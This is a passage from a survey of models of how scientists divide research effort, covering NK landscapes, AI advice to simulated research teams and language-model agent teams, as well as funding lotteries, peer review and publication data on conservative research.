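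The small landscapes show how dividing a problem between specialists can fail when their choices depend on one another. Suppose one specialist controls the instrument and another controls the samples and the analysis. On the K = 0 landscape, each can find the best options for her own part, and together they reach 111. On the K = 2 landscape, a team at 000 stays there, because the first specialist cannot improve the result by changing the instrument alone, and the second cannot improve it with any combination of her two choices while the instrument stays the same.

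In 2023 Samuli Reijula, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Miles MacLeod used this kind of model to study interdisciplinary collaboration. They found that its typical forms are unlikely to find the best solution to a complex problem quickly and can make researchers conservative about methods. The example suggests that researchers become conservative because one specialist's new method makes the joint result worse until her colleagues change theirs, so the team rejects it.

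Decomposability depends partly on how scientists organize their work. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that standards and protocols can let people use a result without knowing how others produced it. A field could therefore make its problem easier to divide by setting such standards. But setting them takes work, and a choice may be harder to change once everyone relies on it.

### When every scientist gets the same advice

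Fazelpour and colleagues used NK landscapes to study what happens when scientists consult an AI system. Each simulated community has 100 research teams, and each team makes 20 choices. Ten are *computational* choices, such as how to analyze data, on which an AI system can give useful advice. The other ten concern matters such as animal studies or how to involve patients. Each team can explore only a limited set of choices by itself.

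In the main runs, K is 9. In each round, a team has a 10 percent chance of looking at its neighbors and copying the best one if that would help. Otherwise it either asks the AI system for advice or tries changing one choice from its own set. Every action takes up the round, even if it leads to nothing. At the highest rate of AI use in the study, teams spend 79 percent of rounds asking for advice and 11 percent exploring on their own.

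The simplest AI system recommends the same ten computational choices to every team that asks, the ones used by the most successful team in the community. A team adopts them only if they improve its own results.

Whether this helped depended on how decomposable the problem was. Fazelpour and colleagues measured decomposability as the share of dependencies that stay within each half of the problem, counting each choice's dependence on itself. When K is 9, a share of 0.8 means that each choice depends, on average, on eight choices in its own half, including itself, and two in the other.

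At 0.8 or above, the community could benefit, mainly when teams used the system at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, the advice helped negligibly at best and did harm at high rates of use. It reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25 percent on average. The community sometimes lost diversity by agreeing on better choices, so the reduction was not always bad.

The hand-built landscapes show why the advice can fail. Suppose the best team uses 111 and the system advises only on the last two choices. A team at 000 that followed the advice would move to 011. On the K = 0 landscape, this move would raise its value from 0.30 to 0.50. On the K = 2 landscape, it would lower the value from 0.60 to 0.40, so the team rejects the advice and wastes a round it could have used to explore.

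Good advice can also do harm, because teams that follow it converge on the same local optimum. Fazelpour and colleagues found that the potential loss was greater for communities with more expertise. The advice helped substantially early on, whether each team could explore 5 choices or 15. By the end, communities of teams with 5 choices still had a small advantage, but those with 15 often did worse than if they had never used the system.

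They then tried two remedies. One was a randomized system that copied its advice from a random team in the top tenth of the community. It worked well on fully decomposable problems, even at high rates of use, but did not help on tightly connected ones. The advice was more varied but still took no account of a team's other choices.

A personalized system instead recommended whichever change to a single computational choice would help each team most. This brought substantial gains where uniform advice was useless or harmful. At lower rates of use, it preserved or slightly increased diversity. On fully decomposable problems, however, the randomized system did slightly better, perhaps because always taking the best single step led teams to nearby local optima.

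The personalized system had access to the true value of combinations that nobody had tried, a large advantage that real systems lack. When Fazelpour and colleagues made it sometimes recommend a random change, it did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same. They also tested a system that could recommend only another team's full set of computational choices, but selected the set that would work best for the team asking. It did much better than uniform advice, which suggests that much of the benefit came from fitting the advice to the team.

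The gains from personalized advice were also larger when teams spent their own time mostly exploring the choices that the AI system could not help with.

Bad advice probably does more harm in practice than in this model. The simulated teams can tell at once whether a recommendation would help, so they lose at most one round to bad advice. A real scientist who asks for advice because she lacks the relevant expertise may not discover a mistake for years.

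### Teams of language models

Researchers have begun to study similar questions in groups of AI systems that do research. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models five rows of scientific data for each problem, asked them to find formulas that fit, and tested the formulas on data the models had not seen.

The main experiment used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, on 100 problems, with 50 calls per problem. Dividing the calls among ten independent attempts worked better than using all 50 on one long attempt, with an average gain equivalent to cutting the error by a factor of five. The median gain was only about 22 percent, so a few large improvements account for much of the average. Ten attempts did better than one on 86 problems and worse on 11.

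One reason may be that long attempts soon stopped making progress. The best formula in a single attempt hardly improved between the tenth call and the fiftieth. Even with ten attempts, the formulas did better than guessing the average value on only 38 of the 100 problems, so performance fell short of a competent scientist's.

Shi and colleagues also compared ways for five agents to share their work over ten rounds:

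- In the *ring*, each agent saw the latest proposal of the agent before it. The average error was about twice as large as for agents working independently.
- In the *star*, four agents exchanged proposals with a central one. The average result was almost the same as for independent agents.
- In the *complete* network, every agent saw what all the others had proposed in the previous round. The average was slightly better than for independent agents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

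This experiment changed the timing of communication along with its structure, so the ring's poor result may not contradict Lazer and Friedman's finding that sparse networks preserve variety. The ring produced a median of only two different formulas per problem, compared with seven for the complete network and between eight and nine for independent agents. But agents in the ring took turns, and each read what its predecessor had just written, so a formula could pass around the whole group within a round. Communication in the complete network had a delay of one round.

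The agents also differed from Lazer and Friedman's in that they received no scores for one another's formulas, so they could not reliably copy only the better ones. Shi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how many different formulas a team produced and how well it did.

The comparison also depended on how the team chose its final answer. In the results above, the team submitted whichever formula from any round best fit the known data. When it could choose only from the last round, the complete network's average error was more than five times that of independent agents. Its agents had evidently found good formulas and then moved away from them. A community that keeps a record of its earlier work can recover from this kind of mistake.

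Shi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra, on 41 problems. The ring network again did worse than independent agents on average. The results for the other two networks were too imprecise to tell whether they did better or worse than independent agents.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a much larger project that tries to organize about ten thousand AI agents like a scientific community. A few hundred of them act as principal investigators and compete for computing time. Each has a role: mavericks propose risky work, followers extend earlier results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute them. The agents present their results at periodic conferences instead of sharing everything at once, so that different approaches have time to develop.

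Asaria and colleagues think such measures are particularly necessary because language models tend to produce the same ideas. They cite a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. Giving different roles to a thousand copies of one model may not be enough to make their ideas differ.

The human in charge asked the agents only to improve the way language models are trained. The agents converged on one method, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One group reported that this could achieve the same quality with about 30 percent less computing, but other groups that tested the underlying claim did not all agree. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet. Asaria and colleagues have not compared the system with a central planner or an unorganized group given the same computing time. They describe its mix of roles as a first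 setting and do not know whether a different mix would have produced a wider range of approaches.

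## Peer review, lotteries and the approaches that get funded

Simulated scientists in the landscape models can pursue whatever approach their rules select, but an academic scientist usually needs a grant before trying a new one. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin objects that earlier models leave out the agencies that decide which projects go ahead. Most agencies rely on *peer review*, in which other researchers judge the proposals. Reviewers judge from what they already know, so they are least able to assess the proposals that differ most from existing work.

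In 1962, Michael Polanyi argued that reviewers should turn away implausible projects, even if that sometimes meant losing a good original one. Donald Gillies later argued that losing a rare breakthrough does far more harm than funding some failures, and proposed choosing projects at random. Funders that have taken up the idea mostly use a *partial lottery*, in which they screen proposals for quality and draw at random among those that pass.

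### A landscape with a funder

Avin took over Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, made it more rugged and added a funder. Each step of the simulation is a year:

1. Scientists work on their patches until their grants end, after two to seven years.
2. A scientist whose grant has ended adds the height of her patch to the community's total. She then applies to work on the highest patch next to it.
3. Newcomers apply to work on patches chosen at random.
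4. The funder picks among all the applicants. Those it rejects leave the simulation.

Discoveries also change the landscape. Completing a project reduces the value of its patch to zero, because repeating a discovery adds nothing. In some simulations, a major discovery also lowers the value of the surrounding patches, because similar results are now less novel, and creates a new hill at a random place to represent the research it makes possible.

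Avin compared five funding rules:

- *Best* funds the highest patches anywhere, as if the funder could see the whole landscape. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- *Best visible* funds the highest patches close to past or present projects and rejects all other proposals. It stands for peer review.
- *Lottery* draws among all applicants.
- *Triage* awards half the grants by best visible and draws lots for the other half among proposals the reviewers cannot judge.
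- *Old boys* renews every grant and admits nobody new.

After 50 simulated years, the choice of rule made a large difference on landscapes of at least 100 by 100 patches (10,000 possible projects), where the lottery and triage often did better than peer review. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* describes a similar model in which choosing by past success did slightly better than choosing at random on small landscapes. Avin thinks 10,000 projects is too many for a narrow specialty but probably too few for a topic as broad as new cancer therapies. The case for a lottery is therefore weakest in a field with only a few approaches, all of which the reviewers know.

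When completed projects only used up their own patches, the all-seeing rule did best. When major discoveries also changed the landscape, it did no better on large landscapes than the lottery or triage. So knowing exactly which projects are most valuable today may not help much if their value soon changes. But Avin ran only five simulations for each setting, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

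### How far reviewers can see

In the main simulations, reviewers judge a project without error if it is within two patches of one that somebody has worked on, and they reject it otherwise. The landscape starts with one scientist for every 200 patches, and each makes 21 patches visible, so reviewers can initially judge only about 10 percent of possible projects. About nine out of ten newcomers therefore have no chance of funding at first, however good their ideas are. If reviewers could see five patches away, they could initially judge about 38 percent of projects.

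The ranking of the rules depends on this range. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three patches away, but its advantage became doubtful beyond that. Triage still did better than peer review at four or five patches.

Avin bases the short range on an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues. Their reviewers gave the highest scores to proposals in which about half the key terms were new to the literature, and much lower scores when more than 70 percent were. Avin assumes that neighboring patches share 50 to 70 percent of their content, so patches two steps apart would share 25 to 50 percent. For three steps Avin gives 6 to 25 percent, which would make proposals at that distance almost impossible to fund. But multiplying the overlaps once more gives 13 to 34 percent, so reviewers might still accept some of them. The lottery also performed best at a range of three,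 so this correction doesn't change the result. However, real reviewers probably have a rough idea of the merit of distant projects, and Avin left that possibility for later work.

### Equal shares instead of a draw

Avin's lottery works well partly because it admits many newcomers, who start at random places and so bring ideas unlike anyone else's. In *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, Sakamoto (2023) objects that most new scientists train in existing laboratories and begin with similar projects. Avin also leaves out *baseline funding*, an older way of supporting unfashionable work by giving every scientist a small, equal share.

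In Sakamoto's model, 20 scientists share a fixed budget. Part of it goes to the five who discovered the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five scientists chosen by lottery or to all 20 equally. A scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row is replaced.

When newcomers always came from other fields, the community did best if the funder awarded 60 to 80 percent of the money by competition, and how the funder distributed the rest hardly mattered. When newcomers always came from existing laboratories, the best share for competition was only 20 to 40 percent in the long run, and baseline funding did better than a lottery except in the very short run. When newcomers came from both, baseline funding was clearly better if fewer than a fifth came from other fields, and the lottery was slightly better if more did.

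Sakamoto's formula for how long scientists survive explains the difference. Suppose the funder awards 60 percent of the money by competition, and a scientist in a barren area never wins any of it. With Sakamoto's standard budget, she lasts about ten rounds on average under baseline funding but only about three under the lottery. Baseline funding gives her more time to cross the barren area and find a hill.

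This assumes that half as much money buys half as much research. If an approach needs a large team or an expensive instrument, equal shares may leave everyone with too little money to pursue it, as Sakamoto acknowledges. A lottery at least gives its winners enough money to do so.

### What competing for grants costs

Writing grant proposals also takes time away from research. In a survey of leading US universities, faculty spent 19 percent of their available research time preparing proposals. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) ask how much this lost research time reduces a grant program's benefit.

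In their model, each scientist has an idea of value v. The funder can't observe v and sees only how strong the proposal is. Good ideas are easier to write up convincingly, so the best proposals tend to come from the best ideas. Each scientist puts in as much effort as the chance of a grant justifies. Some of that effort helps her, because writing a proposal sharpens her thinking, but the rest is wasted.

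In the simplest case, reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Every winner then has to write a proposal so strong that a scientist with the weakest funded idea, of value v*, would only break even by matching it. When the funder awards fewer grants, v* rises and winners have to work harder on their proposals. If only one of many applicants can win, the effort uses up the whole value of the research.

Applicants put less effort into a partial lottery because it sets a lower standard and offers only a chance of a grant. The table compares it with an ordinary competition, using Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative figures and assuming perfect reviewers. Ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, with good ideas rarer than poor ones, and a third of the writing effort is recovered. In both cases the funder supports 15 percent of scientists.

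| Rule | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw among the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds weaker projects but brings a larger net gain. Per grant, it does exactly as well as a competition that funded all of the top 45 percent. Gross and Bergstrom prove that this holds generally in their model, even when reviewers make mistakes.

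Grants also bring prestige and promotion, which benefit the winner but not science. If these are worth another 0.25 to each winner, applicants work harder, and the net gain falls to 0.09 for the lottery and −0.04 for the competition, so science would be better off without the competition.

The evidence for these savings is mixed. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of an application, and researchers spent more time on their proposals. This fits the model, in which effort depends on the value and number of the grants, not on the application form. But Sakamoto cites a survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues in which the time spent on proposals did not change after the funder introduced a lottery. The model describes experienced applicants who have learned how much effort is worthwhile, so savings might appear later, but a funder shouldn't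 count on them until they do.

### Why proposals are more cautious than papers

Reviewers judge a grant proposal before the work is done and a journal article afterward. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) show that this difference in timing can lead scientists to choose different questions. In their model, people value a study by how much it changes beliefs.

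Suppose a study will settle whether a claim is true. The investigator thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being true, and all her colleagues think it has a 10 percent chance. Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example uses a measure in which a conclusive result is worth the square of the distance a belief moves. If the claim is true, her colleagues move from 0.1 to 1, which is worth 0.81. If it is false, they move from 0.1 to 0, which is worth 0.01. The investigator therefore expects the finished study to be worth

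0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65

to her colleagues. They expect it to be worth only

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

The second study tests a claim that everybody, including the investigator, gives a 50 percent chance of being true. Everyone would value settling it at 0.25. If the investigator cares about publication, she prefers the first study, because she expects to surprise her colleagues. If she needs a grant from them, she should propose the second. She can benefit from believing something reviewers don't when they judge finished work, but they judge a proposal by their own odds.

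Reviewers' judgments also depend on whose learning they are asked to consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a conclusive test for life on Mars in a field where 70 percent of researchers are sure there is none and 30 percent are sure there is. A reviewer who considers only what she would learn sees no value in the test, because she is already sure of the answer. If reviewers instead value the test by the share of their colleagues who would change their minds, its average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A funder could therefore ask reviewers how much the field would learn, to encourage studies that settle disputes.

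In Gross and Bergstrom's model, review before the work is done filters out private hunches, whether or not they are good. Gross and Bergstrom don't claim that riskier choices are better for science. If the colleagues' estimate of 10 percent is accurate, 0.09 is the right value and the investigator is overconfident.

### Do reviewers penalize risk?

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 cycles of R01s, the standard research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. They measured each project's risk from the publications it produced, then checked whether the scientist won a renewal. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

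| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Results that were either breakthroughs or failures | −9.5 |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | −11.1 |
| A change of direction from the scientist's own earlier work | −6.9 |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | −4.0 |

These differences are substantial, since about 45 percent of grants were renewed. They may understate the penalty for risk, because the data leave out risky proposals that never won a first grant. However, the study can't prove that risk itself caused the lower renewal rates.

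Some of the penalty may be warranted, since a funder should reject projects that aren't promising enough to justify their risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty is probably too large. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced work that later patents cited more often. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares average renewed grants, and a more tolerant panel would have added borderline ones, which might have done worse.

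Risk also differs from novelty, and in the same data, novel research was more likely to win renewal. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which examined peer review at 49 journals, also departs from the common view that reviewers are biased against novelty. The journals judged finished work, so their decisions don't show how reviewers would have treated the same ideas if they had been proposals.

Reviewers can make research more conservative without rejecting anything, because applicants anticipate their preferences. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five large project grants with three awards of the Dutch Spinoza Prize. The projects funded by grants included risky elements, but applicants had designed them so that these elements could fail without endangering the rest. Interviewees attributed this to the highly selective review. Eight cases can't establish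 how common the practice is, but they show how a field can appear to take risks while keeping its main work low-risk.

### Objections to lotteries

A lottery ignores real information about quality. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when a funder picks at random from all proposals above a threshold, a proposal may win while a clearly better one loses. Defenders of lotteries reply that reviewers' rankings are less reliable than they look. Nicholas Graves and colleagues resampled Australian reviewers' scores to see how funding decisions might have varied. Of 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won it in all 1,000 simulated panels.

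That finding supports randomness near the cutoff, but not for every proposal. A funder can accept the clear winners and draw lots only among those it can't tell apart. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites work on the Swiss National Science Foundation that combines statistical ranking with a lottery in this way. Gross and Bergstrom also consider a lottery with several tiers that gives better proposals better odds. This design wastes less effort than a competition and funds better projects than a simple lottery.

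Critics also expect a lottery to fund more weak work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model it does, although the time it saves can outweigh the loss. In Avin's simulations, peer review protected better than a lottery against poor individual projects when discoveries only used up their own patches of the landscape, but this advantage disappeared when major discoveries also changed the landscape.

The objection most relevant to exploration is that a lottery can choose only among the proposals it receives, and a partial lottery only among those that pass the screening. If scientists submit safe proposals, the winners will be safe too. Screening can also remove unusual work before the draw. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias arose mainly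 in the first stage, when panel members read a short description of the project and the applicant's record. A lottery held after that stage would not help many of these applicants, because they would already have been rejected.

Gross and Bergstrom suggest that a lottery might encourage scientists with unconventional views to apply, though their model doesn't include this effect. A funder that wants unconventional proposals could also screen only for competence and basic soundness. Avin's triage is a more radical version of this, in which the funder draws lots among proposals that reviewers can't judge at all.

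### What funders have learned from lotteries

The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced a lottery for its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation did the same for its "Experiment!" program in 2017. *Mavericks and Lotteries* explains that both programs aim to encourage novel ideas. The British Academy, Science Foundation Ireland and the European Research Council have since made some decisions by lottery too.

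A study cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* associates a German program's lottery before peer review with more women taking part and lower estimated costs. A lottery could have these benefits without leading to more discoveries.

Its effect on discoveries is harder to measure. In 2018 Gross and Bergstrom knew of no empirical comparison of the efficiency of partial lotteries and ordinary competitions, and the spread of lotteries since then doesn't show that they work better. Because chance decides which qualified applicants get money, comparing winners with losers shows what the grants achieved, but not whether reviewers would have chosen better projects. To find that out, a funder could have reviewers rank all the qualified proposals, draw the winners by lot, and later check whether the higher-ranked winners discovered more. Testing whether a lottery attracts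 more unusual proposals would require comparing similar programs with and without one.

### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

A funder can also encourage exploration by giving scientists more time. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long, failure-tolerant grants with the NIH's standard R01s. Azoulay and Greenblatt take the result as evidence that the Institute's grants encourage more risk-taking, but add that it doesn't prove NIH reviewers punish risk, since the difference could come from what the Institute does to encourage it. Comparing two whole programs also doesn't separate the effect of longer grants from the effect of tolerating failure.

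Grant length could matter because, in the bandit models, the value of testing an untried approach depends on how many rounds remain. In the earlier example, the test was worthwhile only with more than six rounds left. A scientist whose funder judges her total results after five rounds should therefore stay with the known approach, while one judged after ten should run the test. But the test will probably fail, so even a scientist with a ten-round grant may avoid it if one failure would keep her from getting the next grant.

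This seems to conflict with Avin's results, where rules that renewed fewer grants led to more discoveries in the long run. In Avin's model, scientists move only to neighboring patches, so only a new person can bring a distant idea into the field. Real scientists can change direction if they have the time and money, although Azoulay and Greenblatt's data suggest that those who do so on a standard grant are less likely to keep it.

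Long grants also leave less room for newcomers. If a funder doubles the length of its grants without increasing its budget, it can make only half as many new ones each year, and it must wait longer to move money away from a poor choice.

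## What data show about how scientists choose problems

In many of the models, scientists crowd onto familiar approaches unless they have a reason to leave. Testing this against real science requires sorting research into familiar and unfamiliar work and comparing how each kind is rewarded. Publication records make this possible for millions of papers, but they omit work that scientists never tried or didn't manage to publish.

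### Old links and new ones

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, did this for biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, to build a network of chemicals. Two chemicals are linked if they have appeared in the same article. The network falls into clusters of closely connected chemicals, which roughly correspond to subfields. Each year's articles can then add links of several kinds:

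- A *jump* involves a chemical that is new to the network.
- A *new consolidation* is the first link between two known chemicals in the same cluster.
- A *new bridge* is the first link between two known chemicals in different clusters.
- A *repeat consolidation* or *repeat bridge* joins two chemicals that an earlier article had already linked.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of links were repeats, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untested pairs grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are not taking full advantage of their growing opportunities. But testing most of these pairs would probably yield nothing useful, and a larger number of them doesn't make the next one more promising.

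The shares are also proportions of links, not of articles. An article that mentions five chemicals contributes ten links. If one chemical is new and the other four have all been linked to one another before, four of the links are jumps and six are repeats, even if the whole article is about the new chemical. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) obscures this distinction when it describes scientists as six times more likely to do "repeat" research.

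Novelty is also an imperfect measure of exploration. A scientist may learn a lot by retesting a doubtful link, but may be almost sure of the result when trying a well-known drug on a close relative of its usual target. So comparing the 14 percent of links that were new with the best share of explorers in a model such as Thoma's can't show that chemistry explores too little.

Scientists seem to move mostly short distances between topics, as they do in the landscape models. Rensselaer's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017) reports that larger changes of interests over a career are less common.

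### What a risky paper earns

To compare rewards, Foster and colleagues classified whole articles and counted their citations in the three years after publication. Articles with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, those with at least one new link but no new chemical averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.90. Citations also varied more for the rarer kinds of link, so a scientist who tried something unusual ran a greater risk of receiving few citations.

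These averages leave out projects that never led to a publication. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should multiply each average by the chance of publication. A new-link project can then expect at least as many citations as a repeat if its chance of publication is at least 76 percent (8.38/11.00) of the repeat's. For a new-chemical project, the figure is 65 percent. If 80 percent of repeat projects were published, for example, 61 percent of new-link projects and 52 percent of new-chemical projects would have to be published to match them.

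Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably succeed less often than that, which would make repetition the best way to collect citations. Their guess is plausible, but the data don't include failed projects, so they can't be used to check it.

They suggest that scientists take the risk in the hope of exceptional recognition. They collected 241,176 articles that winners of 137 prizes had written in the 30 years before their awards. These articles contained a larger share of jumps and new consolidations than the literature as a whole. The difference was small as a share of all links but substantial relative to how rare such links usually are.

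Prizes draw scientists to unusual work here for a different reason than in Kitcher's model, where scientists leave the favored approach because too many others share its prize. The evidence that prizes have this effect is weaker than it looks because it starts with the winners, and many other scientists may have taken the same gambles and won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners started more risky projects, had better judgment or were just luckier.

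### The fastest way to uncover a network

Some of the same researchers asked what scientists should have done instead. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues treat science as a series of experiments that uncover a network of connections between molecules. They measure a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needs to find a given share of the connections known today, as the science writer Philip Ball explains in *Chemistry World*. They used a supercomputer to compare scientists' actual practice with thousands of other strategies.

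Biomedical scientists mostly explored the neighborhoods of central, well-studied molecules, and did so more over time. The efficient strategies instead shifted toward riskier experiments and more distant connections, so the gap between these strategies and actual practice was largest in mature fields. Caution does little harm in a new field, because many of the obvious experiments succeed. Ball describes the conservative choices as generally far from optimal.

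A small example shows why the best strategy might change. Suppose a field has 100 pairs of closely related molecules, 40 of which are connected, and a large number of distant pairs, 5 percent of which are connected. Scientists publish every connection they find but no failures, so they keep repeating one another's failed tests. At first, a test of a close pair has a 40 percent chance of success. Once they have found 37 of the 40 connections, only 3 of the 63 remaining close pairs, or about 4.8 percent, are connected, and a distant pair becomes the better choice.

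Getting that far takes about 184 tests on average. If scientists also published their failures, nobody would repeat a test, and they would need only about 91. UChicago Medicine likewise reports that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery. In the example, publishing failures would also change when scientists should take risks. Untested close pairs would keep their 40 percent chance, so scientists should finish testing those before trying distant ones.

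The estimate of the best strategy relies on hindsight. It rewards strategies for quickly finding links that scientists have since found, so a strategy would get no credit for finding a real link that is still unknown. It also ignores how valuable each link is, but scientists may have good reason to study central molecules first. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang 2009) examined three decades of research on baker's yeast and found that important subjects tended to be studied earlier. It also found that researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. These findings support part of the complaint about conservative research, but they don't show that every early choice of a central subject was a mistake.

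### What can be fitted

Foster and colleagues also fitted a simple model to their network, in which a scientist chooses each kind of link in proportion to the number available, weighted by a bias. The estimated bias toward repeating known links rose sharply over the years. This result largely restates the finding that the shares stayed the same while the untested pairs multiplied.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.983 with the observed choices. The five shares must add up to 100 percent, so only four can vary freely, and the model has four adjustable biases, which means it could match any single year exactly. Foster and colleagues estimated the biases from the six previous years, so the close fit mostly shows that the shares changed slowly. They also had to assume how many chemicals remain to be discovered. They set the total at 250,000 and found that other totals changed the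 size of the biases but not the pattern.

Observing this kind of bias isn't enough to identify its cause. Scientists may avoid new links because they fear for their careers, lack the training, or correctly judge that most of the links are worthless.

Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, describes *mid-level* models, which are abstract simulations with some of their invented numbers replaced by measurements. Harnagel's example is a landscape model of research funding that draws on publication data and on experiments with peer review. When the landscape changed over time, lotteries did about as well as a funder who always picked the best projects. Avin found much the same on large landscapes, although the two models may agree because they share assumptions. Harnagel sees the result as a reason to run pilot studies, which seems about right. Publication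 data can help to set the value, or height on the landscape, of approaches that scientists have tried, but the modeler still has to assume the value of the rest.

Even extensive data may not settle a model's most important numbers. In *An agent-based model of citation behavior*, Chacko, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated how a literature grows, starting from a real network of 491,532 articles connected with research on exosomes, tiny packages that cells release. They added about 700,000 simulated articles over 30 simulated years. They used real data to set the number of references in each article and the shape of the distribution of *fitness*, a fixed score that stands for an article's quality. But they assigned each article's own fitness at random, and they chose how much weight the simulated authors give to fitness, recency, existing citations and closeness to related work.

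Fitness had the most influence on citations in the model, which Chacko and colleagues take as a tentative sign that quality may matter most. Since they built a preference for fitness into the model, the result can't show that real authors have one. Simulated articles with longer reference lists also received more citations when authors favored nearby work. If that happens in reality, citations are a flawed measure of the value of exploration. Starting from a random network of the same size made no detectable difference to citation counts, so the starting network, the most realistic part of the model, had little effect on its main result.

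Modelers can fit quantities that leave a record, such as how many people work in an area, how often they publish and how reviewers score proposals. The quantities that determine the best division of labor are harder to fit. For each approach, a field usually has only one staffing history and one outcome, which is too little data to estimate a success function.

### Do AI tools narrow research?

A new tool can also change which problems scientists choose. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify research that used AI from the titles and abstracts of papers. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

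Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field, they took 1,000 AI papers at random and measured the distance from the group's center to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

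Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists to popular problems with plenty of data, which they work on in parallel without building much on one another's results. In the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, AI assistants narrowed research in a different way, by giving every team the same advice.

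If the benefits to individuals are real, they could weaken the incentive that spreads out Kitcher's prize-seekers. But Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI causes the gains. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can differ in money, ambition or access to data.

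Another problem is that the study identifies AI users by their papers, so scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted. If every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7 percent chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 30 would have a 20 percent chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

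The narrowing is harder still to attribute to AI. Most specialized methods suit some problems better than others, so papers that use one will tend to cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. They may also lie closer together partly because they describe similar techniques. And since AI papers are a tiny part of the literature, they could be narrower as a group without reducing the range of everything else. Evidence that AI contracted science would have to show that scientists dropped other topics because of it, or that fields narrowed more after adopting it than they otherwise would have. The 4.63 percent figure is also a difference in distance, not in the number of topics.

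Most of the data come from before 2023, when scientists mainly used older kinds of machine learning. Hao and colleagues call their findings on language models preliminary.

### The approaches nobody tried

Publication records show which topics scientists neglect, but not whether they are right to neglect them. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and that the facts they do connect tend to come from papers already close together in the citation network. The paper suggests that a lack of resources, a lack of interest, or negative results could explain the missing combinations. A lack of resources may leave good ideas waiting for support, while negative results would mean scientists did well to move on, but both leave the same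 gap in the published record.

We can't learn much about untried unusual projects from the ones scientists tried. Suppose scientists in a field have 1,000 unusual ideas, try the 20 that look best, and succeed with four. That 20 percent success rate is weak evidence of how the other 980 would have done, because the scientists skipped those for looking worse.

Scientists may not notice what they are missing. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, simulated scientists who choose experiments in different ways. Those who let their theories guide the choice missed part of what there was to find, and they could not tell because their theories fitted the data they had collected.

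A funder could learn more by choosing some neglected projects at random, as Avin's triage does with proposals that reviewers can't judge. But measuring a low success rate takes many trials. If 100 randomly chosen projects all failed, the true success rate could still be 3 percent, because at that rate all 100 would fail about one time in twenty. A field with 1,000 such projects would have about 30 that work at that rate.

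## The quantities one would have to know about alignment research

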